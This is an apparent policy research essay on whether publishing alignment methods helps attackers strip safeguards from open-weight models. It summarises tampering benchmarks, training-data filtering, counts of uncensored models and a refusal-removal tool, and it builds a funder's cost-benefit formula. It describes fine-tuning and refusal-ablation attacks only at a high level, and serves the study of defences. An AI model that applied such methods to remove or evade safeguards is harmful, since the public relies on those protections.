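*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the nine were harmless further training of the sort an ordinary business might do. An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

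A model that agrees to every request but can no longer reason well isn't much use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. When they dropped this condition, the version of one Qwen model that appeared most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on that test.

Even with the condition, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's score above 0.74. The worst scores for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless further training did less damage. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

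Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. The judge's score was 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter one, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 and a smaller one 0.81. These differences are much smaller than the growth in the safety gap, because the judge's score depends heavily on willingness, which is close to its maximum at every size.

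Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to undo. Hossain and colleagues tested seven of them on three models, with poor results. With four of the defenses, the average harm score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both chat models. Two others destroyed most of the Llama models' general knowledge, and the average harm score was still at least 0.70. The seventh, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

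Some defences did better against a weakened attack. After tuning, one reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this might stop someone who makes a single low-effort attempt, or protect a business that trains on data with a few bad examples. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model that Hossain and colleagues tuned this way still scored at least 0.82.

### What an attacker needs to know

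None of these attacks required knowing how the model had learned to refuse. Hossain and colleagues adjusted each attack to each model by trial and error, which anyone with the weights can do.

Their results also allow a crude check of whether attackers need to know the details of a model's safety training. They describe the Llama models as having had substantial safety training, and say the details are unknown for Mistral and Qwen. After malicious tampering, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all had average scores of 0.82 to 0.85. If attackers needed those details, the Mistral and Qwen models should have been harder to tamper with than the Llama models.

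This comparison is only suggestive, and Hossain and colleagues don't draw it. The three families differ in many other ways. For example, Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before any tampering. Nobody measured how long a person would need to set up each attack, so a description might still have saved some time.

Published descriptions of alignment methods may save attackers little time or money, though. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even an attack with thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that people have already produced thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. If a published description cut the cost of an attack from $40 to $20, it would be true that publication made safeguards easier to remove, but the difference would hardly matter.

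Other publications probably help attackers more than descriptions of safety training do. One of the methods Dombrowski and colleagues used came from research into how models represent refusal internally. Both *TamperBench* and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* come with free software for developers to test their own models before release. These tools are alignment artefacts too, and they plausibly reduce the skill an attacker needs.

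Labelled safety data can be used to weaken safeguards as well as to build them. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released over 330,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, 55% of them labelled "unsafe", and acknowledged that someone could use them to train a harmful assistant. Attackers don't always need such data, though, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

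### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals fail because the knowledge is still in the model, a developer could try to stop the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with text related to biological weapons removed from the training data for some of them.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list of biological keywords and flagged those with enough matches. Over 90% of documents passed. A small language model then checked whether the flagged documents really concerned hazardous biology, which took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so for the main part of training they skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They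 used the second stage only in the milder of two versions of the filter, and only for the last part of training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. These questions are easier than they look, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that didn't show the options. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology, they did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

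The main comparison was with *circuit breaking*, a post-training defence meant to scramble a model's internal processing of hazardous text. In earlier tests, it had been among the hardest defences to undo.

| Test | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, before tampering | Slightly better when the options are hidden | Slightly better on multiple choice |
| Further training on hazardous biology | Holds for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much earlier |
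| Harmless further training | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Tampering and supplied answer together | Fails | Fails |

In the most important test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models still resisted learning the material. They estimate that this was more than ten times as much adversarial training as the post-training defences could withstand. Filtering was less effective against an attack on the models' internal workings, which raised their multiple-choice scores but failed when the options were hidden. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

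Filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. This is less of a concern when the person has already found the right paper and can read it without the model. But a model might explain a paper that the person couldn't follow, or search for papers on their behalf. Casper and colleagues weren't aware of any direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at finding information about it.

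Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the effects were much less durable. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on inclination. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, but a model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Filtering therefore couldn't replace refusals for every kind of harm.

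Teaching models false biology on top of the filtering didn't help, and often made them score better on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess well.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) called careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Their statement, the Singapore Consensus, had more than 100 contributors, but it is weak independent confirmation because it relied on *Deep Ignorance* for this point and Stephen Casper was a lead writer of both. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment used fairly small models that hadn't had instruction tuning. There is also evidence that the details of a filter matter. Casper and colleagues report that a form of filtering OpenAI applied to its open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective.

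### Safeguards that can be public

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Kerckhoffs's principle* became a standard rule of cryptography. Secret designs tend to leak, and keeping them secret means others can't check them for mistakes.

A model trained on filtered text comes fairly close to meeting this standard. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtering code and a detailed account of the method. They also carried out the attacks themselves, with full knowledge of the defence. That knowledge didn't help much because the model lacked facts that someone had to supply. They withheld only their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", apparently the hazardous documents that the filter had removed, which are a bit like the key in this analogy.

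But a cryptographic key is a random number that only its owner knows, whereas most hazardous biology is already in papers and textbooks. The owner can also replace a stolen key, but a developer can't replace the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards also have a far smaller margin of safety than ciphers. Each extra binary digit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every possibility, so a designer can easily make that search infeasible. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can manage 100 steps of training can almost certainly manage thousands more. They think the real obstacle is collecting good data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless stand-ins. This suggests that researchers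 can safely explain how a filter works but should be careful about releasing the text it removes.

Ordinary refusals fall short of Kerckhoffs's standard because they fail even when attackers know nothing about them, so secrecy can't protect them. Secrecy could do more for a safeguard that works until somebody understands it, such as a new defence with an unusual weak point. Keeping the design private might delay attackers, but probably not for long, because anyone with the weights can experiment on them as often as they like without the developer noticing.

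Secrecy would also make weak defences harder to expose. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial training. When other researchers test the defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Five of the models in *TamperBench* were defended versions of Llama 3 that the defences' inventors had released. If they had kept the models private, outsiders would have found it much harder to discover how little protection the defences gave.

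### Who publishes tampering tests

A developer can tamper with its own model before releasing the weights, to learn how much harm an altered copy could do. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, testing what the models could do after adversarial training, and published the results in a separate paper. This is the appropriate test for an open-weight model because users can alter the released version, and by October 2025 the larger gpt-oss model had over 3 million downloads a month.

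Hardly anyone else reports tampering tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most popular open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI had published tampering tests. The reports for several popular image and video models didn't mention tampering tests.

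Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may run tests they don't publish. Their survey stops in October 2025, and developers have since released many stronger open-weight models. But in July 2026, the Singapore Consensus still described worst-case testing of open-weight models as uncommon.

Most developers of open-weight models already disclose little about how they made their models safe, but this secrecy has not stopped people from removing the models' refusals. Attackers can easily find out for themselves that tampering works, so published tampering tests would be more useful to governments and other companies, which have much more difficulty learning how dangerous an altered copy might be.

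### The missing experiment

To test directly whether publishing alignment methods makes safeguards easier to remove, researchers could give the same model to two groups of equally skilled teams. One group would receive a full description of the model's safety training, and the other would receive only the weights. Both would try to remove the safeguards without making the model less capable, and the researchers would record how much time and money each team needed. A third group could receive the safety dataset as well, to show whether the data helps more than the description does.

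The teams wouldn't have to work with anything dangerous. A developer could use an unpublished method to train a model to refuse all questions about cheese, then challenge the teams to make it answer them.

*TamperBench* is fairly close to the half of this experiment in which teams have only the weights, since its attacks didn't depend on knowing how a model had learned to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* resembles the other half, because the attackers had designed the defence. But the two studies used different models and measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much a description of the defence helps attackers.

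The choice of model would matter. If every team could remove ordinary refusals in an afternoon, the experiment would show only that a description can't save more than an afternoon. A model with a stronger defence, such as filtering combined with circuit breaking, would allow a larger difference to appear. The results would also be more relevant to the future, when better defences might give attackers a real reason to study how they work.

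Suppose teams take ten hours on average to remove a safeguard, with a standard deviation of five hours. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would need about 16 teams in each group to detect that a description saved five hours, and about 100 in each to detect a saving of two hours. A small study could therefore miss a modest benefit to attackers, but a two-hour saving would be a poor reason to keep safety research secret.

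## Counts of publicly shared models with their safeguards removed

People have been removing safeguards from open-weight models for years, and many upload the results to Hugging Face, where researchers can count them. If alignment publications help people remove safeguards, more altered models should appear after an important publication, and models should be altered more often when their developers have described the safety training in detail.

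### Why the counts differ

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 language models without safeguards on Hugging Face by July 2025. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 by that September. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted only 3,471 original altered models, although its data ran until March 2026. Altered models weren't disappearing. The studies counted different things:

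| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload dates | March 2022 to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Method | Searches, then a neural network that used links between related models and datasets | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | Keywords and known uploaders, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Main count | 11,598 | 8,608 | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | Included | Included | Counted separately (8,164) |
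| Models that never had safety training | Included | Included if they matched a keyword | Excluded by definition |

Most of the gap comes from copies. After someone uploads an altered model, other people often compress it to run on home computers and upload their own versions. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original, so a model usually remains available after the original is deleted. About three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues counted were compressed copies, and excluding them reduces the total to about 2,950. The comparable figure for 10a Labs is about 4,000, which includes 547 models that combine altered models with others.

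Lin and colleagues also counted models that had never had safeguards. Five of the ten most downloaded models in their study were base models, and these five accounted for about 50 million of the roughly 179 million downloads. The most popular, a base model from the French company Mistral, had 20 million. Because these models had no safeguards to remove, their downloads show little about the demand for altered models and nothing about whether publications help people remove safeguards.

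Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which would match models made for interactive fiction even if nobody had altered their refusal behavior. The 8,608 uploads he counted made up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face. They had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not many more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen chat model.

10a Labs used the narrowest definition. GPT-5 sorted the uploads that the searches had found and rejected 30% of them, but nobody checked its sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

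CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* cites the newest count, in which Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found more than 29,000 uploads in late September 2026 that advertised a lack of safeguards. The count relies on uploaders' claims about their models and probably includes many copies, so comparing it with 3,471 would greatly exaggerate the growth.

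### What altered models do and who uses them

Uploaders' claims to have removed a model's safeguards can be wrong, so Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. Larger altered models weren't consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

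GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj graded 300 of them himself and agreed with GPT-5 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. An older Llama model he tried as a grader agreed with him only 68.3% of the time, so studies that use a weaker grader may be quite inaccurate. The graders did not check whether the answers would work, and they counted vague, partial answers as compliance. Some of the requests were unsafe mainly under Chinese rules on political content.

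Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with 55 harmful prompts. Models without safeguards answered 69% of them, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. In both studies, many supposedly unrestricted models still refused some requests.

Counts of applications come closer to measuring use. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and included general chatbots and tools for processing documents.

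Lin and colleagues had classed only 14 of the 229 applications they found (6%) as malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. Two people had read the documentation for each application, whereas 10a Labs used automated classification and a different definition of malicious. The increase from 6% to 25% may therefore reflect the different methods more than a change in the applications.

Most of these projects seem to be small. The applications in the 10a Labs study had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to "likes") in total, an average of about seven each. Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three forums known for advertising malicious AI services, and 32 of them were related to models without safeguards.

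There is even less evidence of serious harm. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. Nobody can monitor models that people run at home, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

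### A research finding and the tool that followed

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in June 2024, when interpretability researchers published a finding about how language models refuse requests. People soon used the finding to remove refusals, but this took some technical knowledge. A free tool released in November 2025 automated most of the work.

People uploaded an average of 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards, according to 10a Labs. The number of accounts that had ever produced one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

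The tool probably caused most, but not all, of this increase. It accounted for about 54% of new altered models in early 2026, or roughly 183 of the 338 a month. The remaining 155 or so a month weren't attributed to the tool, and they alone are well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may also have come from the tool, because 10a Labs couldn't identify the specific method behind 38% of the originals. But some people who used the tool would have altered models anyway, and the earlier average may be a poor baseline if uploads were already growing.

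The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the tool's creator was claiming people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The 10a Labs figures imply only about 800 original models by early March. The number may have grown very fast that spring, or his total may include copies.

By July 2025, about 13 months after the finding became public, Lin and colleagues could identify 548 models that people had altered by using it, or about 42 a month. Even if nobody would otherwise have made any of these, the finding alone added far fewer models each month than the tool did later. Lin and colleagues also found 1,620 models made by further training on unsafe data or on data without refusals, although people had been using that method for longer.

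People could also remove safeguards without using the finding, by training a model further. This older method evidently worked. Sokhansanj describes a team that used it to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models altered by further training answered 78% of the harmful prompts, compared with 68% for models altered by using the finding, though each group had only 12 models.

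The number of altered models was already growing before the finding. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new models without safeguards in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. Sokhansanj saw the strongest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the finding came out. This timing is the best evidence that the finding had an immediate effect, but developers were also releasing many new open-weight models then, and Sokhansanj links earlier jumps to such releases.

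The tool still depended on the finding and might not exist if the researchers had kept the finding private, so part of the later increase is due to both. According to NPR, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by this method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and they by then outnumbered models altered in other ways.

But the 17-month gap suggests that a modest delay in publishing the finding might not have delayed the tool. Its creator could have started much earlier, so something else seems to have determined when he did. If the finding had been published in December 2024, the same tool could still have appeared in the month it did. This argument is weaker if the tool built on what people had learned in the meantime. Lin and colleagues found six public scripts for applying the finding, and these may have been necessary steps toward the tool.

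An alignment funder would therefore have had more reason to worry about code that makes such a method easy to use than about the finding itself. The finding mostly helped people who already understood how models work, many of whom could have removed the safeguards through further training instead. The code helped people who could neither apply the finding themselves nor train a model further, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

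The tool may have had little effect on how widely people used altered models. Developers were creating about 30 applications a month with these models in mid-2024 and 140–188 by late 2025, but 10a Labs found that the acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the tool came out. The acceleration coincided with improvements to a service that makes models easy to run on a home computer. The documentation for 43% of the applications mentions that service, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. A single family of altered models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because the service offers it by default.

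A developer needs only one altered model that works, so more altered versions of the same chatbot add little once they have it. The tool for removing safeguards matters more when a stronger open-weight model comes out, because people can then get an unrestricted version sooner.

### Documentation or popularity

If descriptions of safety training help people remove safeguards, one would expect people to remove them more often from models whose safety training is well documented. Hossain and colleagues knew more about Llama's safety training than about Qwen's or Mistral's, and OpenAI gave few details of how it trained gpt-oss.

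A model family's popularity could also explain its number of altered uploads, so the table compares each family's altered uploads up to March 2026, including copies, with all the models that people had built from that family by mid-2026. The counts of altered uploads are estimates based on percentages from 10a Labs, and the totals come from a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

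| Family | Altered uploads | All derived models | Altered per 100 derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 3,800 | 151,448 | 2.5 |
| Llama | about 3,700 | about 32,000 | 11 |
| Google's models | about 1,200 | 82,506 | 1.5 |

Mistral had about 1,100 altered uploads, but Constellation Research doesn't give a total for it. Google's rate is probably too low, because the altered models are all from its Gemma family while the total covers everything Google has released. Qwen's total covers several more months of uploads than its altered count, and correcting for this would raise its rate to about 3.

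Popularity doesn't fully explain how often people alter a model. People altered Llama about as often as Qwen, even though Qwen had nearly five times as many derived models. The gap in popularity looks even larger when measured by downloads. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Meta had 227 million in 2026.

Meta's fuller account of its safety training could partly explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. Llama may also appeal more to hobbyists who want unrestricted chatbots, while companies and researchers may build on Qwen for other purposes. Some of the difference may come from labelling. Sokhansanj classed about half of the models in his study as Llama, but he included anything tagged "llama", which could cover other developers' models that use the same architecture.

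Changes over time fit models' popularity better than their documentation. Chinese models, mostly Qwen, made up 1% of new altered uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, then stayed close to half. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, still disclosed little about its safety training in 2025, so better documentation is an unlikely cause of the rise. 10a Labs thinks people chose Qwen mainly because it was widely used. In Sokhansanj's data, Gemma's share also rose, from 4.2% before March 2025 to 11.9% afterwards. The later figure is close to Gemma's share of all new derived models, which *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts at about 10%.

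Sokhansanj suggests that another explanation for Qwen's rise is Alibaba's thorough instructions for customising its models. Nobody has tested this. If he's right, documentation matters, but the kind that helps is ordinary product support, which companies would publish even if alignment researchers published nothing.

Detailed accounts of safety training don't seem to make removal more effective either. The altered Llama models in Sokhansanj's test were among the least compliant, while some altered Qwen models were among the most. If Meta's disclosures had helped people remove safeguards, one would expect the opposite. The strength of Llama's original safeguards doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the unaltered Qwen models refused even more requests. With only 20 altered models spread across many families, the difference could easily be chance.

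The evidence on gpt-oss is too vague to help. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel mention "hundreds" of altered versions but give no exact count and no comparison with the number of ordinary ones.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only a handful of model families that differ in age, size, licence and audience, and nobody has measured documentation on a common scale. A better test would measure whether people alter new models sooner when the developer has explained more. One case suggests that they don't need to wait for an explanation. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times. Google didn't publish its full technical report on the model until July 2026, at least a month later, though he may have had a shorter description on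 the day of release.

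## How a funder can count the costs and benefits

Most of the evidence on reused datasets and altered models concerns work that was already published. A funder has to decide earlier, when a researcher proposes a dataset or method and nobody knows who will use it. The funder also has more influence then, because it can attach conditions to the money.

### What funders ask for now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

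Some of the funding comes from Britain's science ministry, DSIT, whose standard grant agreement largely leaves decisions about publication to the researchers. They own what they produce and can spend the grant on publishing it, but the agreement doesn't require them to release anything openly. The ministry also gets an irrevocable worldwide licence to reproduce, publish and sublicense all the material in support of other projects.

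The agreement has no clause on misuse of the results or on gains in AI capability. Its closest provision is a general duty to obey the law, including export controls. If a project began to produce something dangerous, the ministry could change the project's scope or end the grant, but no clause expressly lets it stop the researchers from publishing. Other members of the coalition can use different agreements.

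AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Applicants should explain how they will share their findings. They should also consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but this requirement comes under feasibility, so it probably means risks to the project rather than risks from it.

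AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) tells applicants that whether they need approval to publish would depend on the project and its funder. Projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information. The fund also accepts projects that investigate new threats, whose results may be the riskiest to publish.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It doesn't mention open publication, licensing, misuse of results or capability gains, though the later grant agreements may cover them. Fundable expenses include paying companies that generate human data, so an applicant could have proposed a new preference dataset.

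| Document | Open publication | Licensing | Misuse of results | Capability gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT grant agreement | Allowed as an expense | Researchers own results, ministry gets a broad licence | General duty to obey the law | Nothing |
| AISI application guidance | Applicants plan how to share findings | Nothing | Nothing explicit | Nothing |
| Open Philanthropy safety call | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

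Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did discuss capability gains in another programme. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, acknowledged that the projects might speed up AI by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. The funder still expected a net benefit, because the budget was modest and the projects would build specific tools instead of improving the underlying models. It also tried to define the call to avoid rewarding work on agentic or deceptive abilities.

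The same funder explained its view of capability gains in a call about forecasting tools but not in its call for alignment research. It may have thought the balance was obvious for alignment. Christiano's estimate supports that view for the field as a whole, but individual projects can be far from the average.

### A dual-use assessment in every paper

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think technical alignment papers should routinely include a short assessment of dual-use risk, explaining whether the technique makes irresponsible or malicious people more likely to misuse AI systems in dangerous ways. This is a small change that funders could easily adopt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that a government that greatly increases its spending on alignment faces the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse.

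Their discussion suggests that such an assessment should cover who can apply each technique. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it with a prompt. RLHF requires at least the ability to train the model further, and altering internal representations requires access to the model's internals. People who download an open-weight model can do all three. A paper on editing representations therefore needs to cover users of open-weight models in much more detail than a company's ordinary customers.

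For a refusal dataset, the assessment might include the claims that the release contains 20,000 harmful answers, that training on them would take an open-weight model and a few hours of computing, and that similar answers are already public. Readers could check each of these claims, so they are more useful than a general statement about taking misuse seriously.

The proposal covers only misuse, so a paper could pass the assessment while making every open-weight model more capable. The assessment also comes late, because by the time researchers write the paper, they have spent the money and have strong reasons to publish. A funder could instead ask for the assessment in the application, when the plan is still easy to change. It could also ask what users would rely on without the work and how soon somebody else would publish something similar.

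### The formula

Those answers would supply much of what a funder needs for a rough estimate:

net value = diffusion benefit − capability cost − safeguard cost

Each term measures the difference publication makes. To add the terms, the funder has to measure them in the same unit. The examples below use dollars of expected harm, which is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. This is crude, but a funder who approves a grant has already accepted some exchange rate between money and risk.

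The inputs are:

- T is the number of months until an equivalent appears.
- N is the number of developers or auditing teams that adopt the work.
- b is how much expected harm each adopter avoids per month because of it.
- g is each adopter's capability gain, in benchmark points, over the best alternative they already have.
- k is the expected harm from giving one adopter one extra point for one month.
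- r is the number of extra safeguard removals per month.
- H is the expected harm from each successful removal.

The formulas are then:

diffusion benefit = T × N × b

capability cost = T × N × g × k

safeguard cost = T × r × H

The kind of adopter matters as much as the number. Developers without a safety team may become much safer by using a refusal dataset, while a large company may learn nothing from it. The value of b is an average over all adopters.

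The value of k should account for the good that more capable models do. Someone who thinks open-weight models prevent more harm than they cause would make k negative, which would turn the capability cost into a benefit.

The hardest step is estimating how a change in difficulty affects the number of removals. The examples start from 300 removals a month, rounded from the 10a Labs count for early 2026, and assume that making removal 1% easier leads to 1% more removals. That assumption is a guess. People might respond much more strongly when a tool makes technical skill unnecessary, and hardly at all when it saves an experienced user ten minutes.

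### Replaceability applies to both sides

Suppose publishing a dataset prevents $100,000 of harm a month and causes $200,000. If an equivalent dataset would otherwise appear in six months, publication prevents $600,000 of harm and causes $1.2 million, for a net value of −$600,000. If the equivalent would appear in one month, the net value is −$100,000, so publication is still harmful but does less damage.

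If someone else was about to release the same thing, both the benefits and the costs of publishing it first are smaller. A researcher who wants to publish might apply this only to the costs, counting six months of benefits but one month of costs, which makes the net value appear to be +$400,000. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the benefits as inevitable while blaming the researcher for all the harm.

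If T is the same for every cost and benefit, it changes the size of the net value but not its sign, so it doesn't affect whether a finished dataset should be public. T can still determine whether the dataset is worth paying for, since a funder shouldn't spend $1 million to get a small benefit one month sooner.

AISI's *Grants* page describes a similar test for a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, which asks for research that wouldn't happen without its funding. The test is a sensible way to avoid paying for work that would happen anyway, but passing it also weakens an applicant's argument that somebody else would soon have caused the same harm.

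Coefficient Giving's point about its modest budget has a similar weakness, because a small programme speeds up AI less than a large one but also does less good. The budget only suggests that the effects will be small. The choice to work on tools rather than better underlying models is a reason to expect those effects to be good.

T sometimes differs between users. For example, a company might wait a year for a good refusal dataset while attackers already have one that suits them. The funder can then use different values of T, but should have evidence for each. It should also avoid counting the same fact twice. If r is already low because attackers have other methods, those methods aren't a reason to shorten T as well.

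The formula also assumes that the effects end when the equivalent appears. If an early release leads to follow-up work that nobody would otherwise have done, both the benefits and the costs can last longer.

### Four grants of $1 million

The following examples use invented figures, with H at $10,000 and k at $1,000 throughout. The grants pay for a general helpfulness preference dataset, a dataset of refusals, a detailed account of a developer's safety training, and a method for making safeguards harder to remove, along with its evaluation.

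| | Helpfulness data | Refusal data | Account of safety training | Tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months until an equivalent (T) | 6 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Adopters (N) | 200 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Harm avoided per adopter per month (b) | $500 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Capability gain in points (g) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Extra removals per month (r) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Diffusion benefit | $0.60m | $3.00m | $2.40m | $1.26m |
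| Capability cost | $1.20m | $0 | $0.12m | $0 |
| Safeguard cost | $0 | $0.36m | $0.72m | $0.54m |
| **Net value** | **−$0.60m** | **$2.64m** | **$1.56m** | **$0.72m** |

The helpfulness dataset has the most adopters because almost any chatbot developer could use it. The gain is only one point because good public datasets already exist. In the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, the best dataset beat the runner-up by less than two points. The safety benefit is small because learning to be helpful doesn't teach a model what to refuse.

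The refusal dataset adds no capability, in line with the Tülu 3 results. Besides refusals, it includes examples of unsafe answers, which make removing safeguards 1% cheaper.

The account of safety training has fewer adopters, but some of them are auditors, whose findings could affect many users. It probably also includes general training advice, so it gets half a point of capability. The example assumes it makes removing safeguards 2% cheaper.

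The tamper-resistance figure also depends on the chance that the defence works. Suppose the defence would prevent $50,000 of harm a month for each developer if it worked, partly by reducing the number of successful safeguard removals, but has a 20% chance of surviving serious attacks. It is then worth $10,000 a month on average. The evaluation adds $4,000 whether or not the defence works, because it shows developers how much to trust the defence. But the evaluation also includes attack code, which makes removing safeguards 1% cheaper.

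If a grant has to produce more than $1 million of net value to be worth its cost, the funder should pay for the refusal dataset and the account of safety training, but not for the tamper-resistance work or the helpfulness dataset. The tamper-resistance work would be worth publishing if somebody else had already paid for it, but the helpfulness dataset would not.

A funder with better uses for its money would require more net value. If its next-best grant would produce $2 million of net value, it would fund only the refusal dataset.

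### What would change each decision

A different input matters most for each grant.

| Grant | Input | Publish finished work if | Pay for the work if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | Harm per capability point | Below $500 | Not even at zero |
| Refusal data | Adopters | More than 6 | At least 23 |
| Account of safety training | Rise in removals | Below 6.3% | Below 3.6% |
| Tamper resistance | Chance the defence works | Above 4% | Above 26% |

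People who disagree about the helpfulness dataset probably disagree about open-weight AI in general. If one person thinks each extra point does $2,000 of harm a month and another thinks it does none, more research on the dataset won't resolve their disagreement. But they could still agree not to fund it, because even with no capability cost, the dataset produces only $600,000 of benefit. The benefit is that low because good substitutes exist and a better one is six months away.

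The benefit of the refusal dataset depends on how many developers would otherwise release models that rarely refuse. An estimate of fifty may be too high, because a small company can download a chatbot that already refuses dangerous requests. Only developers who train from a base model need to add refusals themselves. A funder could ask the applicant to name likely users. If the applicant can't name 23, the grant is probably not worth $1 million.

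The decision on the account of safety training depends on how much publishing it would increase safeguard removals, which nobody has measured directly. The tampering tests suggest that attackers don't need to know how a model learned to refuse, so the assumed increase of 2% may be too high. But if the increase were 6%, the net value would fall from $1.56 million to $120,000. For a model that runs only on the company's servers, the extra removals would be close to zero, and the net value would rise to $2.28 million.

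The record of earlier defences suggests that a 20% chance of success may be too high for the tamper-resistance method. Filtering the training data worked better in *Deep Ignorance* than the defences in *TamperBench*, so a funder should consider what kind of defence the applicant proposes.

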